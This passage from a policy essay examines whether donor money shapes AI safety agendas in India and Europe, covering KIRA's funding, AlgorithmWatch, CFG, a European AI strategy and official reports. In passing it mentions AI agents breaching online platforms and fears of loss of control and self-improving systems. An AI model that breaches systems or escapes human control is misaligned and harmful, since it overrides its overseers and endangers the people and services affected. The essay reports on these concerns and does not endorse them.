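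Industry had its own reason to be relaxed about a slowdown in AI development. The head of Nasscom, the technology industry's association, said Indian companies would have five to ten years' worth of existing AI to put into use even if all innovation stopped, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought the wider use of AI and its consequences mattered more to India for now than a slowdown in developing the most advanced systems.

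Some Indian writers took the danger more seriously. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspected the company heads of serving their own interests but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The environmental magazine Down To Earth, in *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026), reported on AI agents that had breached online platforms and on researchers who wanted safety work to catch up before companies deploy frontier AI widely. In *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, the columnist Arun (2025) imagined a terrorist with instructions for producing biological weapons. He argued that India should respond by building its own frontier models, since nobody would listen to it otherwise.

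Others started from problems at home. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* argues that India needs a dedicated AI law to protect its workers and serve national development, and that copying European or East Asian rules would not be enough.

The proposal for a national institute could serve either agenda. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had presented it as a chance to run the first such institute in the Global South, one that would attend to emerging economies and to problems within India. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* still called for one. It argued that other countries would otherwise define AI safety for the developing world, and India would be left with their definitions. This resembles the critics' complaint about American donors, except that the outsiders could be foreign governments or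 companies.

Ministries and newspapers seldom depend on AI safety grants, though some donors pay for journalism. So Indians can evidently come to worry about advanced AI, or decide not to, without grant money influencing them. The debate doesn't show whether money has changed an Indian group's agenda. Finding out would require a group with known donors and several years of published work, and no such group has been found.

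### European groups and the AI Act

In Europe, AI safety groups and digital rights groups have mostly lobbied on different parts of the AI Act. The KIRA Center in Berlin wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, as well as narrow systems such as driver assistance. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, it argued for binding transparency and testing requirements, and wanted developers, not only users, to be responsible for meeting them. In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed on a text with such requirements, and KIRA urged the German government to approve it.

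AlgorithmWatch, also in Berlin, concentrates on how institutions use AI. It wants a ban on remote biometric identification that would apply to both old and new software. A lawmaker could vote for both groups' proposals, and AlgorithmWatch also approves of testing models for dangerous abilities. But the groups compete for money, press coverage and lawmakers' time.

KIRA depends heavily on a donor that isn't American, the GTR Foundation, which is linked to the German investor Jan Beckers. In 2025 the foundation gave €110,000 to €120,000 of the €170,000 to €180,000 that KIRA received in donations, or between 61% and 71%. The rest came mainly from Reinhard Wiesemann and the Mercator foundation, and KIRA received no public grant of more than €10,000. The 2025 donations can't explain a position that KIRA already held in 2023, though earlier gifts might have influenced it.

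KIRA's more recent proposals are about national security and economic strength. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"), Fox and Leicht (2025) complained that Germany and Italy were missing from the international network of such institutes. KIRA wants a German institute to study AI-enabled threats, advise the government and eventually have access to classified information, but not to act as a regulator. It has also proposed ways to build data centers faster.

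The Brussels think tank CFG has similar interests. Its *AI Preparedness* groups its recommendations under competitiveness, digital sovereignty and global governance. The most urgent measures include a unified European capital market, which would help AI companies raise money, and salaries high enough to attract AI experts into government. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has supported some of CFG's programs, but a unified capital market is an unlikely priority for a donor who cares only about extinction.

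These proposals mainly respond to a concern that Europe is losing economic and political power, so they fit poorly into the categories of catastrophic risk and present harms.

### A strategy without a named funder

That concern is also central to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group that wrote it, and KIRA's head, Daniel Privitera, led the editing. The contributors include former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the economist Philippe Aghion and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They warn of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and of loss of control over AI systems. They also argue that Europe could lose out even if the world avoids these dangers, because the wealth and power that AI creates would gather elsewhere.

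Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, reports that the two want Europe to raise its share of the world's AI data center capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. They also want willing countries to use Europe's control of key technology as leverage. The main example is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* leaves out many present harms. It lists subjects beyond its scope, including AI's effects on the information people receive, the environment, education and child safety, as well as military AI, the distribution of economic gains and the health of democracy. It calls all of these important and urgent. Discrimination and police surveillance aren't on the list, but they also don't fit easily into the strategy's main themes, which are access to frontier AI, economic strength and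 safety.

The authors state that no company, government or EU institution funded, commissioned or directed the work. They don't mention foundations, so one may have funded it. A member of the Arq Foundation was a special advisor, and special advisors helped with matters other than content. That help could have been money, but it could also have been introductions or publicity. Another special advisor came from the think tank Bruegel.

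Foundation money may have helped indirectly. KIRA's register entry of June 2026 lists Privitera and two of the seven research leads, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht, as lobbyists, and KIRA gets most of its money from donations. Another research lead works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. If any of them worked on the strategy during paid hours, their employers' donors covered part of the cost. But all the contributors took part in a personal capacity, and there is no public evidence that a foundation chose the subjects.

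Fox's earlier work is another possible explanation for the scope. According to AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), a workshop announcement, Fox also co-wrote a widely read scenario, published in June 2026, in which Europe falls behind in AI and loses its economic and political influence. The strategy looks like a response to that scenario, so a donor who paid for it would probably have been supporting people who already held these views.

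Other Europeans would have started with people's rights, even in a strategy about power. In EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* (2026), Stefanov, Novossiolova and Markov draw on the first steps to enforce the AI Act to argue that rights, rather than scale, can become Europe's real leverage over AI.

### Official concern as a rival explanation

By 2026 a group could conclude that advanced AI was an important subject without hearing it from a donor. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), published by the mainstream Brussels think tank CEPS, describes an increasingly divided debate in which some people fear AI-built weapons and systems that improve themselves. It reports that fears of losing control grew as AI agents arrived. California and New York had defined catastrophic or critical harm in legislation, and representatives of Rwanda,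 Nigeria and Kenya had advised on the *International AI Safety Report*.

The EU also gave think tanks a reason to write about frontier AI. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes a forum of developers, investors, academics, think tanks and national officials. Their advice feeds into an initiative to make Europe more competitive, sovereign and secure in frontier AI. A policy group in Berlin that wants officials to read its work would choose to write about frontier AI even if its donors were indifferent.

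This makes timing much less useful as evidence. If a group won an AI safety grant in the summer of 2026 and published its first paper on loss of control that autumn, the grant might have prompted the paper, but so might the calls for a slowdown in September. Earlier changes are easier to interpret, because a group that switched from studying welfare algorithms to studying human extinction in 2019 had far fewer headlines and official reports to follow.

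Official concern isn't completely separate from donors' money, either. Open Philanthropy backed the OECD project on existential risk and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, so some of the officials whom groups now follow may have learned about the subject through a donor's program. But donors can't have produced all of this concern, because governments would have had to respond to models that help people break into computer networks even if no foundation had funded a fellowship.

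Comparing groups with different donors helps a little in judging whether donors influence agendas. AlgorithmWatch is in the same city as KIRA and saw the same news, but in 2026 it was still campaigning against biometric surveillance. Its staff may believe this work matters more, and its funders may also prefer it.
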